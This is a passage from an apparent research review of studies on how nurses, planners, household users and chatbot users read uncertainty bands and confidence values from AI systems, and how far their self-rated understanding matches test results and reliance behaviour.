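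Last month's record may have helped a little. The share of participants who found the day with the most uncertain absence forecast rose from 44% (7 of 16) to 75% (12 of 16). But they also named wrong days, and on average only 40% of a participant's list was right. This improvement was the only significant difference among 15 comparisons of scores, and chance alone would produce about one. Participants had also completed two rounds of practice by then, and their average score on the other uncertainty question fell.

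### Less confident decisions

The band also made people less sure of their decisions. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band, a significant drop. With last month's record added, the average was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either.

Given the test scores, most participants' lower confidence seems more likely to come from confusion than from understanding the uncertainty. Some loss of confidence would be reasonable, though, because a planner who sees that Wednesday's demand could be anywhere between 2.5 and 5.5 nurses should be less sure of her roster than one who sees only "4". The researchers found no link between performance and confidence, but they measured performance only with the three questions that all versions shared. It is therefore still unknown whether people who understood the band were more or less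 confident than those who did not.

Many participants saw little use for the band. Of the 44 remarks about it or its note, 23 were negative and only five positive. One participant asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said that, as a shift planner, they got little from a program that reports uncertainty, but added that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan extra staff. That is the right use of the band, but the prototype did not suggest it. The counts are rough because the four researchers classifying the remarks failed twice to reach their own standard of agreement and had to simplify their categories together before continuing.

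One participant wondered why the system could calculate absences exactly on some days and not on others. The question had no real answer because the researchers had constructed the intervals by hand. With real intervals, an experienced manager might have recognised the uncertain days, such as those around a school holiday, and used them to work out what the width meant. The forecasts and staff numbers also did not always fit the participants' own wards. Results from one hospital and one kind of display may not hold elsewhere. Rollwagen and colleagues note that in some earlier studies people understood prediction intervals without any explanation and felt more confident with them. They suspect that the profession and its tasks explain the difference.

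The researchers report eye-tracking results only for a second task, so the results don't show where people looked when they misread the band. In the second task, the system proposed six changes to a roster, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". With reasons, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the proposals (a median of 23.7% instead of 18.8%) and a smaller share on the roster. They accepted about four and a half of the six proposals either way. The researchers suggest that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced checking. That may be so, but a proposal with a reason also has more text to read, which would by itself increase the time people spend looking at it.

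It is unclear how far these findings apply to other operators. A ward manager plans weeks ahead and can ask a colleague, whereas the man at the positioning console has to decide within minutes whether to leave his post. A radiologist can look at the image again, but a planner can't check next month's absences in advance. Rollwagen and colleagues also remark that researchers have studied how displays of uncertainty affect decisions more than whether people understand them.

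### Wanting the number and reading it

Health professionals say they want to know how uncertain a model is. In an online questionnaire reported in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 22 of 23 health professionals at least slightly agreed that knowing the uncertainty behind a recommendation is important. Ten strongly agreed, the largest share for any question in the study. The participants also wanted to know which features of the patient had led to the recommendation. Their interest in uncertainty was a little stronger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

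These answers show what people want from a system they have not yet seen. The participants then tried CORONET, a tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. It shows a score from 0 to 3 on a coloured bar and recommends discharge below 1.0 and admission above 1.0. It does not display uncertainty, but Wysocki and colleagues argue that the score and its cut-off gave users a stand-in for the model's confidence.

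The score is a poor measure of the model's confidence because it estimates severity. In the data behind the model, 0 means the patient went home, 1 means they were admitted, 2 means they were admitted and needed oxygen, and 3 means they died. A patient who is certain to be admitted without needing oxygen should score about 1. So should a patient with even odds of going home or needing oxygen, because the average of 0 and 2 is 1. A doctor who took a score near the cut-off as a sign of doubt would be right about the second patient but wrong about the first.

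Nineteen of the 23 said that the coloured bar was easy to interpret, but no question tested whether they knew what the score meant. The nurses who were shown a display of uncertainty were much less enthusiastic about it than these 23 had been about the idea of one. The two groups had different jobs and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Even so, a supplier cannot find out whether customers could use the uncertainty by asking whether they would like to see it.

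A correct confidence value might not have prevented the worst errors in this study. In two of the ten invented cases, the tool wrongly recommended discharge because it accounts only for COVID-19 and the patients had problems related to their cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice in one case and 11 in the other. A confidence value calculated from the same inputs might well have been high, because those inputs included nothing about the treatment problems.

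### Bands in the home

People without professional knowledge of the task have had similar trouble. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave ten English households a smart radiator valve and a tablet for seven weeks in early 2023. When electricity prices change every half hour, customers can save money by heating less when power is expensive. The researchers' application, Squid, learnt from each household's adjustments how warm they wanted a room at a given price. The 18 participants knew that the researchers would stage fake cyberattacks in the second half of the study, but their comments on the charts come from interviews before the attacks began.

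The underlying model is a straight line: the higher the price, the lower the temperature. One chart showed this line with a shaded band around it, labelled as a confidence region. The width of the band depends on the variance of the model's prediction:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + \mathbf{x}^{\top} \Sigma\, \mathbf{x}$$

The first term is the random scatter that the designers assume in people's choices. The second is calculated from the price ($\mathbf{x}$) and the model's remaining uncertainty about the line ($\Sigma$), and it shrinks as the household makes more adjustments. A second chart showed the uncertainty about the line as an ellipse, with preferred temperature on one axis and sensitivity to price on the other. Short pop-up texts beside both charts explained that a larger region means more uncertainty.

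McAreavey and colleagues call the confidence regions the least successful part of the explanations. One participant thought the band marked "safety zones" and that anything between its edges was fine. His partner called it "our comfort zone" and took its edges to be the lowest and highest temperatures the couple wanted, with the best one in the middle. A third asked whether it showed where the AI thought his temperature was going to be, which was close to the truth, but said he hadn't really understood it.

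Reading the band as a comfort zone is an understandable mistake, because the chart shows temperatures that the system has learnt from the household. But a wide band can mean that the system has recorded too few adjustments, so a user who wants better predictions should make more of them. A user who takes the band for her own range of acceptable temperatures will instead leave the system alone, thinking that it has already learnt her preferences well.

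A few people read the regions correctly. One said the region "tells you how confident the system is". Another was surprised, with good reason, that the band spanned almost 10°C. With the value the researchers chose for β, 0.33, the scatter term alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.7°C, so a 95% band would never be narrower than about 6.8°C, however many weeks the household spent teaching the system. A user who had correctly learnt from the pop-up text that a wide band means uncertainty, and who kept adjusting the heating to narrow it, would eventually have been disappointed without knowing why.

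Like the nurses, the participants had trouble mostly with the uncertainty. The researchers found no participant with a wrong idea of what the system was learning, and several explained well how it traded warmth against cost. Nearly all participants had a university-level education and all described themselves as confident with technology, so people with less schooling might find the regions even harder to understand. However, the participants had little practice with these charts, which were on the page they used least, and several had not watched the videos the researchers sent them. One participant said that he liked AI because it makes life easier, and that four graphs for one radiator were too much.

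Another complained, much as the nurses had, about a simpler chart without a band: "A piece of information that doesn't drive a piece of action is pointless information." Most of the others were content with that chart. But his complaint suggests that some users ignore a display because they see no decision that depends on it, and that a clearer legend would not change their minds.

### Slowing down without understanding

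Lay users may benefit from seeing uncertainty even if they cannot read it precisely. In 2023, Prabhudesai and colleagues had 17 lay decision-makers estimate house prices with three kinds of help: an interactive chart of the data, a machine-learning system that gave only predictions, and the same system with its uncertainty shown. According to Rollwagen and colleagues, the participants who saw the uncertainty thought more deliberately and relied less on wrong predictions.

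The house-price result looks more encouraging than the hospital results, but both could be the same effect. In both studies, showing uncertainty made people hesitate. Hesitation is useful when the prediction is wrong, and it counted as a gain in the house-price study, while the nurses reported it as lower confidence. Hesitation also doesn't prove that people have read the display correctly, since a confusing display can slow them down too. For example, a planner who mistakes Tuesday's peak for uncertainty will hesitate on the wrong day.

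### What chatbot users think confidence is

A single percentage leaves more room for different readings than a band does, though it seems simpler. For *When Should I Trust This?*, researchers interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in March 2025, who all used AI at least weekly. The participants saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. In one design, the answers came with the figures 85% and 30%.

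Some people took the confidence figure as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source the chatbot cited. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had checked its answer ("you double-checked, you verified"), so she would not need to. Several people switched between incompatible interpretations during a single interview, which suggests that they were making up a meaning when asked for one.

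These readings lead to different behaviour. Take an answer of 20 sentences marked 85%. If the number is the chance that the answer is correct, about 15 in 100 such answers are wrong, perhaps entirely. If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, 17 sentences are right and three are wrong, and the user may decide that the sentence giving the dose is probably right. If it is the share that matches the source, the answer could closely match an unreliable website. If it means that the chatbot has already checked the answer, the user has no reason to check it again. *When Should I Trust This?* warns that people who read "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check too little, but the researchers did not observe anyone doing so.

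The interviewees agreed more about what would count as a failure. They would generally accept a correct answer marked with low confidence, though they would find it confusing. They were less accepting of a wrong answer marked with high confidence. One person said this would make him "very mad" and he would probably not use AI again. He would probably soon give up on even a perfectly calibrated chatbot, because if it gave every answer 85% confidence and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in the first ten answers would be about 80%.

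Eight interviews can show that an interpretation exists, but not how common it is. In May 2025, the researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. The survey did not ask what confidence means, but it showed that people rely on it little in practice. Seventy-nine percent said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 77% said the same about legal matters. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People mostly looked things up elsewhere online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Nearly 45% were quite or extremely confident that they could judge the accuracy of an answer, but the researchers again did not test whether they could.

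The third part was an experiment with 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the screenshot included one of several displays of confidence or sources, or no such display. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so wrong answers were as likely as right ones to show high confidence. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

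Participants rated answers shown with high confidence only slightly higher than those shown with low confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on average). If they had taken 85% and 30% to be the chances of a correct answer, and believed them, the gap should have been far wider. The gap did not differ detectably between percentages, high/low labels and the other displays of confidence. Participants may have interpreted the indicator differently, doubted its accuracy, or hardly noticed it. The researchers did not ask how participants understood it, so the result is compatible with all three explanations.

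The participants were hardly better at judging the answers themselves. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, although one of the wrong answers was to water a snake plant every day. This supports the idea that lay users often cannot check an output against what they know. A confidence value could be very useful to them, but only if it is calibrated and they understand it.

People's preferences also did not predict how each format affected their trust. Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. But in the experiment, before participants learnt whether the answer was right, those who saw percentages trusted the chatbot least and those who saw a plain "high" or "low" label trusted it most. The difference was small and disappeared once they knew. Trust then rose by about half a point for right answers and fell by almost one and a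 half points for wrong ones. The fall was somewhat larger when the chatbot had shown high confidence.

These findings concern impressions, since participants saw one screenshot, had no decision to make and never used the same chatbot twice. An operator who sees hundreds of confidence values in a month has a chance to learn how they relate to the results.

### Numbers without labels

One experiment studied how people interpreted numbers stripped of almost all meaning. In *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues reported on 96 students on an AI course, who had already sat exams on the method involved, and 53 people from an online work platform, who said they had no knowledge of programming or AI. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded explorers.

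The robots made the same moves and differed only in what appeared beside them. One explained its moves in ordinary language. Another only announced them, for example "I will move right". The third displayed a row of unlabeled numbers. These were Q-values, the system's estimates of how useful each available action would be, but the researchers did not tell participants this or show which number belonged to which action. Q-values look similar to confidence values on a screen, but they are different quantities.

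Participants ranked the three robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence participants had in them, and whether participants would give them a second chance after a failure. People without an AI background ranked the robot with numbers below the one that announced its actions on everything except intelligence, where they showed no clear preference among the three. The AI students found the robot with numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its actions. They were also more inclined than the other group to rank it highly for understandability and confidence.

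Ehsan and colleagues conclude from the rankings and participants' reasons for them that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, the AI students more so. The rankings are good evidence of this for the students, since the robots behaved identically and the numbers had no labels. They are weaker evidence for the other group, because ranking three identically behaving robots as about equally intelligent is correct. The groups also differed in more than AI training, since the students all came from one university and the others were paid online workers.

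People trained in machine learning can also overrate numbers. These students had learnt to expect numbers to contain something useful, and apparently gave the robot credit for it even when they couldn't tell what the numbers were. People without this training ranked the robot low for understandability but average for intelligence. They seem to have noticed that they couldn't follow the numbers, but not to have thought less of the robot for it, so a user's admission that she doesn't understand a display is no sign that she distrusts the system behind it.

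Professional background can also change what people look for in a number they do understand. Ehsan and colleagues describe an ethnographic study, based on observing people at work, in which business analysts and data scientists looked at the same accuracy score. The analysts used it to judge whether the system was good or bad overall, while the data scientists wanted to know whether the system's errors were false alarms or misses. The type of error usually matters more to an inspector, because a missed defect and a false alarm have very different consequences.

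### Misreadings and the actions they invite

The interpretations below come from interviews, recordings of people thinking aloud and, for the AI students, rankings. Several are based on what one or two people said. The last column describes what someone who took the interpretation seriously would do at work or at home, though none of the researchers recorded anyone doing these things.

| What people took the display to mean | Who showed this reading | Wrong action it invites |
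|---|---|---|
| The highest or lowest point of a band marks the most or least uncertain day | Nurses and shift planners (Rollwagen and colleagues) | Keeping spare staff for the busiest day instead of the least predictable one |
| The band is the forecast | Some of the same participants (Rollwagen and colleagues) | Planning for the edge of the band as if it were the expected value |
| The band is a safety zone | One home-heating user (McAreavey and colleagues) | Treating every value inside the band as harmless |
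| The band is the user's own comfort range | Another home-heating user (McAreavey and colleagues) | Leaving the system uncorrected when it needs more input |
| The percentage is the share of the answer that is accurate | Some chatbot users (*When Should I Trust This?*) | Acting on the part that matters most, in the belief that the errors are elsewhere |
| The percentage shows how closely the answer follows its source, or how far sources agree | Some chatbot users (*When Should I Trust This?*) | Not asking whether the sources are any good, or whether they copied one another |
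| High confidence means that the system has already checked | One chatbot user (*When Should I Trust This?*) | Skipping one's own check |
| Unexplained numbers are a sign of intelligence | AI students, and to a lesser degree people without AI training (Ehsan and colleagues) | Choosing or trusting a system because it displays figures |
| An accuracy score is a verdict on the whole system | Business analysts, in a study cited by Ehsan and colleagues | Accepting a system without asking which kind of error it makes |

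## Comprehension tests compared with people's ratings of their own understanding

Misreading a display does less harm when the reader knows she is unsure. A ward manager who finds the shaded band confusing can ask a colleague, but one who confidently mistakes its peak for the most uncertain day has no reason to ask. Several experiments have tested lay users on explanations of machine-learning systems and also asked them how well they thought they understood. Most found that people overrated their understanding, though the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

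### Two scales without a common unit

The obvious method is to subtract people's test scores from their self-ratings. Suppose a group rates its understanding at 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and answers 55% of the questions correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rating becomes

$$\frac{4.2 - 1}{5 - 1} = 0.80$$

and the understanding gap seems to be 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25.

People's ratings of their own understanding are hard to compare with their test scores because the two use different units. Nobody told the participants that 5 means every answer right or that 3 means half of them, and someone who ticks 4 may only mean "well enough for my job". The gap between rating and score also depends on how hard the researchers make the test. With a few easier questions, the same people might score 80% and the gap would disappear. Comparing two groups that took the same test and used the same scale is safer.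 If both score 55% but one rates itself at 4.2 and the other at 3.4, at least one group is misjudging itself, although the numbers don't show which.

A sounder method is to ask people, after each question, how likely they think it is that their answer is right. Researchers then subtract the share of correct answers from the average confidence:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - x_i)$$

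Here $n$ is the number of questions, $c_i$ is the person's confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and $x_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An inspector who is 80% confident on average and gets six of ten questions right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Both numbers now refer to the share of right answers. Engineers check the calibration of a system in the same way.

The gap between confidence and score has some of the same weaknesses. Someone who guesses at every three-option question and says "33%" each time has a gap of about zero but understands nothing, so the gap means little without the score. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so if the inspector is 30 points overconfident on half the questions and 30 points underconfident on the rest, her average gap is zero. The method also assumes that participants use percentages as probabilities. The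 chatbot users who took 85% for the share of an answer that was accurate might well mean something other than a probability when they give their own percentages.

### Low scorers and luck

Luck alone can make the lowest scorers on a test seem to overrate themselves most, which accounts for part of the Dunning–Kruger effect. If 100 people take a ten-question test, each with a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and all correctly expect to score about six, chance will still spread out their scores. About 17 of them will score four or less, with an average of 3.6, and will seem to overrate themselves by 2.4 questions. Another 17 or so will score eight or more, with an average of 8.3, and will seem to underrate themselves by 2.3.

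Real people differ in ability, which makes the artefact smaller but doesn't remove it, especially when the test is short. The limits of the scale add to it, because someone who scores zero cannot underrate herself. One remedy is to sort people by their answers to half the questions and compare their self-ratings with their answers to the other half. In the example, people who did badly on the first half would average 60% on the second, and their apparent overconfidence would disappear.

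The artefact doesn't affect the average for the whole group. The 100 people expect six right answers and get six on average. The artefact therefore doesn't undermine a claim that people in general overrate their understanding, but showing that the least competent do so most takes more careful evidence.

### What an explanation leaves unsaid

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) asked 200 lay users how confident they were in each of their answers. The participants were crowd workers in the United Kingdom, and 79% said they had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. They read explanations of a model that used measurements such as glucose and body mass index to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The explanations did not include confidence values.

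Each participant saw four explanations:

- a bar chart ranking the measurements by their overall importance to the model
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two of the measurements vary (a decision surface)
- a sentence giving the smallest change that would alter the prediction (a counterfactual)
- the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed how important insulin was to the model but not whether more insulin would raise or lower the predicted risk. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

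On the statements that the explanations gave enough information to judge, 85% of participants were right for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. They did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open, where the best result was 39%, for the counterfactual.

Participants were more overconfident about what the explanations left unsaid than about what they said. For statements about what the explanations said, average confidence was 72 and average accuracy was 64%, a gap of about 8 points. For statements about what they left unsaid, average confidence was 67 and accuracy was at most 39%, a gap of at least 28 points. Confidence was only about 5 points lower for these statements, while accuracy was at least 25 points lower.

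Xuan and colleagues write that people gauged their confidence accurately on stated information, meaning that with all four explanations, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. But on the open statements, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". That difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

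The reversal may also have occurred because some participants ticked "cannot infer" when they didn't know the answer. That choice was always wrong for statements that an explanation settled and always right for those it left open. Unsure participants would then lower the average confidence of people who answered wrongly on the settled statements and of people who answered correctly on the open ones, even if nobody had recognised the limits of an explanation. Participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because they expected a questionnaire to have proper answers. This could account for part of the 28-point gap, but they still reported fairly high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

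How easy participants found an explanation was a poor predictor of these mistakes. They found the bar chart and the map easier than the other two explanations, and understood more of what they showed. But they recognised the limits of both less often than they recognised those of the counterfactual. Participants who scored well on the stated information did no better on the unstated information than those who scored badly. A user who finds a chart easy may therefore understand what it shows and still draw conclusions it doesn't support.

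People may read too much into a confidence value in the same way. Someone who correctly reads 87% as 87 right answers in 100 might be just as sure that it rules out a severe drift. The experiment makes this plausible but did not test it.

### Why more information may not help

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) looked at how people reach such conclusions. They interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw explanations of the score, again without confidence values, and generally understood what each one showed. When asked about something an explanation didn't show, they rarely said that the information was missing and usually based an answer on their own assumptions.

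One explanation used curves to show how an applicant's score would change if a single factor, such as the rate of on-time payments, rose or fell. All nine participants used the curves to decide which factors had mattered most to the applicant's actual score, and one picked the factor with the steepest curve. But a steep curve shows only that changing the factor would change the score a lot. If the applicant's payment record was average, it may have done little to raise or lower the score relative to other applicants' scores.

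The researchers then showed participants three explanations on one screen that together contained all the answers. Participants often stuck with the one they liked best and treated the others as confirmation, or ignored them when they conflicted with it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct participants' misunderstandings either, because it never told them what was wrong with their earlier reading.

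In the online experiment that followed, 316 crowd workers each saw either the curves or a bar chart of how much each factor contributed to one applicant's score. Most said they had little familiarity with AI. One group received the explanation with a short note. A second group could also ask a chatbot questions, and it pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation and why. For the third group, the chatbot then also showed a different explanation that answered the question. Everyone took the same kind of test afterwards without the chatbot. Four of the ten questions could be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

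| Share of questions answered correctly | Note only | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot explains limits and adds another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Bar chart, four answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Bar chart, six unanswerable questions (calculated from the rows above) | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

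With the bar chart, the people with a chatbot did better on the answerable questions. This suggests they hadn't simply learnt to tick "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered their scores on those questions. They spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group with only a note, so extra practice may explain some of their advantage over that group. It can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, because they spent almost the same amount of time.

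Xuan and colleagues' results are good evidence that lay users can learn to recognize what information an explanation leaves out. They don't show that users became better judges of their own understanding, because the researchers asked them how easy and detailed the explanation was, not how confident they were in each answer.

### Writing it down, taking a test, seeing the marks

People may also discover the gap when they have to use what they think they know. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the original experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth to machine learning in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Forty people from a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers, who were required to have a degree, took part online on their own.

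Participants played private lenders looking at 16 loan requests. Each request came with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment, and colours showed how each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered this risk from an average of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the risk by 7 percentage points. The display showed a risk score and an explanation of it, but no confidence value. Participants rated their understanding of the model several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, a 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also knew the effect of each value and how the facts interacted.

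| When participants rated their understanding | With moderator (40) | Online alone (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Six of the eight test questions asked which of five ranges the model's risk estimate would fall into, and the other two asked participants to pick the borrower with the highest or lowest risk from three. The moderated group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for blind guessing. Most participants in both groups rated their own understanding lower at the end than they had after exploring the explanations.

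The online group's rating of 4.63 rescales to 0.61, and its score of 2.66 right answers out of eight is 0.33, so subtracting the score from the rating gives a gap of 0.27. But the group's answers were only 1.2 ranges away from the model's on average, and counting neighbouring ranges as correct would have made the gap smaller. Chromik and colleagues avoided this dependence on marking by comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ones.

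Writing an explanation significantly lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, which spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it. The online group spent 6.7 minutes and hardly changed its ratings. Taking the test did not lower the average rating in either group, so most people seem not to have noticed how badly they were doing. The online participants reconsidered only after seeing their results, when 67% of them lowered their ratings. Employers may therefore learn little from asking staff whether a quiz on a new display was difficult, and would do better to mark the quiz and show staff the answers.

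At the end, the online participants rated their understanding 0.7 points lower than they had before seeing any explanation, although they could predict the model's behavior somewhat better than chance. Either they had overrated themselves from the start or a bad mark made them too modest, so the final drop isn't a pure measure of earlier overconfidence. Some lowered their rating after getting five of the eight questions right. People with lower scores tended to cut their ratings more, but with only eight questions, some of them had been unlucky.

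Chromik and colleagues call people who, like the lender, use a system's predictions to make decisions "operators". The participants were lay users, in this report's sense, playing the lender's role. The researchers caution that physicians and risk managers may reason very differently.

### With a confidence value on the screen

*Why not both?* (2025) is closer to the subject because most of its participants did see confidence values. The participants were American crowd workers who judged whether a person earned more than $100,000 a year. The abstract gives 120 participants and the methods section 112. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw its confidence value. A third group saw both, plus how often the model correctly identified people in each income class. The fourth saw all of this and charts showing which features influenced the model's predictions.

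After each of 16 cases, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I understand the model's decision making process" from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered nine multiple-choice questions, such as which feature had most influenced a given prediction or what change would reverse it. None of the questions tested whether participants understood what the confidence value meant.

The group with the charts did better than the prediction-only group on four of the five kinds of question. When asked which feature had mattered most for one person, 64.3% of the chart group answered correctly, and nobody in the other three groups did. Yet the prediction-only group did not rate their own understanding significantly lower than the chart group did. *Why not both?* suggests that people with little information assume that the model reasons as they do.

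That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. With about 28 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in ratings. The 64.3% comes from a single question. Even if that question had eight options, about ten of the 84 people without charts should have guessed the answer, so they probably shared a wrong belief about that case. The researchers also excluded people who failed a short chart-reading quiz beforehand, but only from the group that used charts.

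People who saw confidence values without charts rated their understanding significantly lower than those with charts. *Why not both?* attributes this to caution, since these participants knew the model was sometimes unsure. If so, confidence values could make users less sure of their own understanding as well as of the system. However, the paper reports no significant difference between this group and people who saw predictions alone, which is the comparison needed to show such an effect.

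Participants also rated their understanding 6.7% higher in cases where the model was confident. This figure includes the group that never saw a confidence value, and the paper reports no sign that the effect differed between groups. Something about the cases may therefore have raised the ratings, rather than the displayed value. If the value did contribute, high confidence might lead people to overestimate both the system and their own understanding of it.

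### Choosing displays by how clear they feel

Suppliers often ask users whether a display is clear, since that is cheaper than a test. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, show that the answers can be badly misleading. They asked 100 crowd workers which of four goals, such as eating dots or staying alive, a program was pursuing as it played the video game Ms. Pacman. For each question, participants were given one of four types of explanation, none of which included a confidence value. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

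People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of what the program had done in a similar situation, but only 28.7% of the time with a sentence describing its next move. Yet they rated their understanding of the two almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5.

A third type of explanation highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the program's next move. Participants were "confident" or "very confident" in 47% of their answers, but only 24% of those answers were right. "Confident" doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage, but it should mean better than a guess. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, since several said they found the survey or the explanations confusing. Towers and colleagues also included no attention checks during the main questions, and careless answers would have lowered the scores.

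### A result in the other direction

People don't always overrate their own understanding. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, showed 15 people a screen with a sample patient's estimated risk of type 2 diabetes and asked them to imagine it was their own. The screen also showed the population average, the factors driving the estimate and figures on the model's accuracy. The main number was a risk score, not a confidence value. The participants were acquaintances, classmates and relatives of people in the researchers' circle, and most had a background in science or technology.

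Participants rated their understanding of each part of the screen from 1 to 5, and the researchers graded what they said about it in interviews. Of the nine people with complete ratings and grades, six received higher grades than they had given themselves. On questions about the inputs they could change, such as weight and smoking, eight of the nine did. One participant greatly overrated their own understanding.

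Nine people is a very small sample. If overrating and underrating were equally likely, six or more of the nine would err in the same direction as these six about a quarter of the time. Eight or more would do so only about 2% of the time, which is stronger evidence. But the researchers' 4 and a participant's 4 don't necessarily mean the same thing, and a stricter marker could have turned underrating into overrating. Ngai and colleagues did not test the difference for statistical significance.

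The interviews suggest another reason some ratings were low. One participant didn't know what "T2D" meant. Another wondered whether the risk applied to the next ten years, a lifetime or something else, which was a good question that the screen didn't clearly answer. A careful reader who notices missing information may rate her understanding lower than someone who assumes an answer without noticing the gap, so a low self-rating doesn't always mean poor understanding.

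### What a test of operators would need

These results may not apply to nurses, inspectors or control-room staff. An operator may notice that she has misread a display because her reading clashes with what she sees at work. She may also feel that she understands a display because it shows familiar things. The study of nurses and shift planners who misread the uncertainty band came closest to a direct test, but the participants rated their confidence in their staffing decisions, not in their reading of the chart.

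Researchers could test this directly by adding one question. After a planner names the day with the least certain forecast, they could ask what she thinks the percent chance is that she is right. If 16 planners answered three such questions each and about half the 48 answers were right, the share correct would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or more if each person's answers tended to be right or wrong together. A study of this size could detect a gap as large as the one for unstated information among the 200 crowd workers, but it would probably miss a gap of 8 points.

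## Experiments on reliance: what people do with the number

How well people can explain a confidence value may not show how they will use it, so experiments on reliance record which outputs people follow and which they override. Typically, a participant first answers alone, then sees the system's answer with its confidence value, and then gives a final answer. The researchers know which of the system's answers are wrong, so they can count how often people switch to wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). They can also change only the confidence value to see how much it affects behaviour.

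Such experiments can show whether people follow high values more than low ones and whether they notice when the values are wrong, but not what people think the number means. Suppose two inspectors pass items marked "sound, 87%" and re-examine those marked "sound, 62%". One understands the number, and the other only knows a colleague's rule that anything above 80 is fine. They make the same choices, but might differ if the factory started making brake parts. The first would then have a reason to check the 87% items too, because she knows that about 13 in 100 of them are not sound.

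Poor use doesn't prove misunderstanding either. Someone who passes everything may be short of time, or may think that mistakes are cheap.

### Better-placed trust, but no better decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight facts, such as age and occupation, and showed for each fact how many in ten people who shared it earned that much. Participants gained five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one, and they learnt the outcome after every case.

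Half of them also saw a confidence value, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was correct for similar individuals. This wording is about as clear as a confidence value can be, because it gives a frequency and the reference class. The researchers had checked that the values were calibrated.

The values helped people adjust their trust to the case, even when they had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's prediction. But this did not make their final decisions more accurate. A little algebra shows how that can happen. Let $p$ be the calibrated confidence value for a type of case, and $h$ the chance that the person gets such a case right alone. If she decides for herself instead of following the model, her chance of being right changes from $p$ to $h$, so she gains only if

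$$h > p$$

A user can infer from a low confidence value that $p$, the model's chance of being right, is low, but she can't infer $h$, her own chance. A profile that combines an advanced degree with part-time work may be as hard for her as for the model. If she gets 58% of the "6 out of 10" cases right, she will get two fewer right per 100 by using her own answers instead of the model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibrated trust may help only when people know things that make up for the model's errors. They told half the participants that the model did not use marital status, which the participants could see. But leaving it out lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so knowing it gave people little to add.

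An operator can often add more, for instance by looking at the sea or the patient. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight versions.

### When the confidence values are wrong

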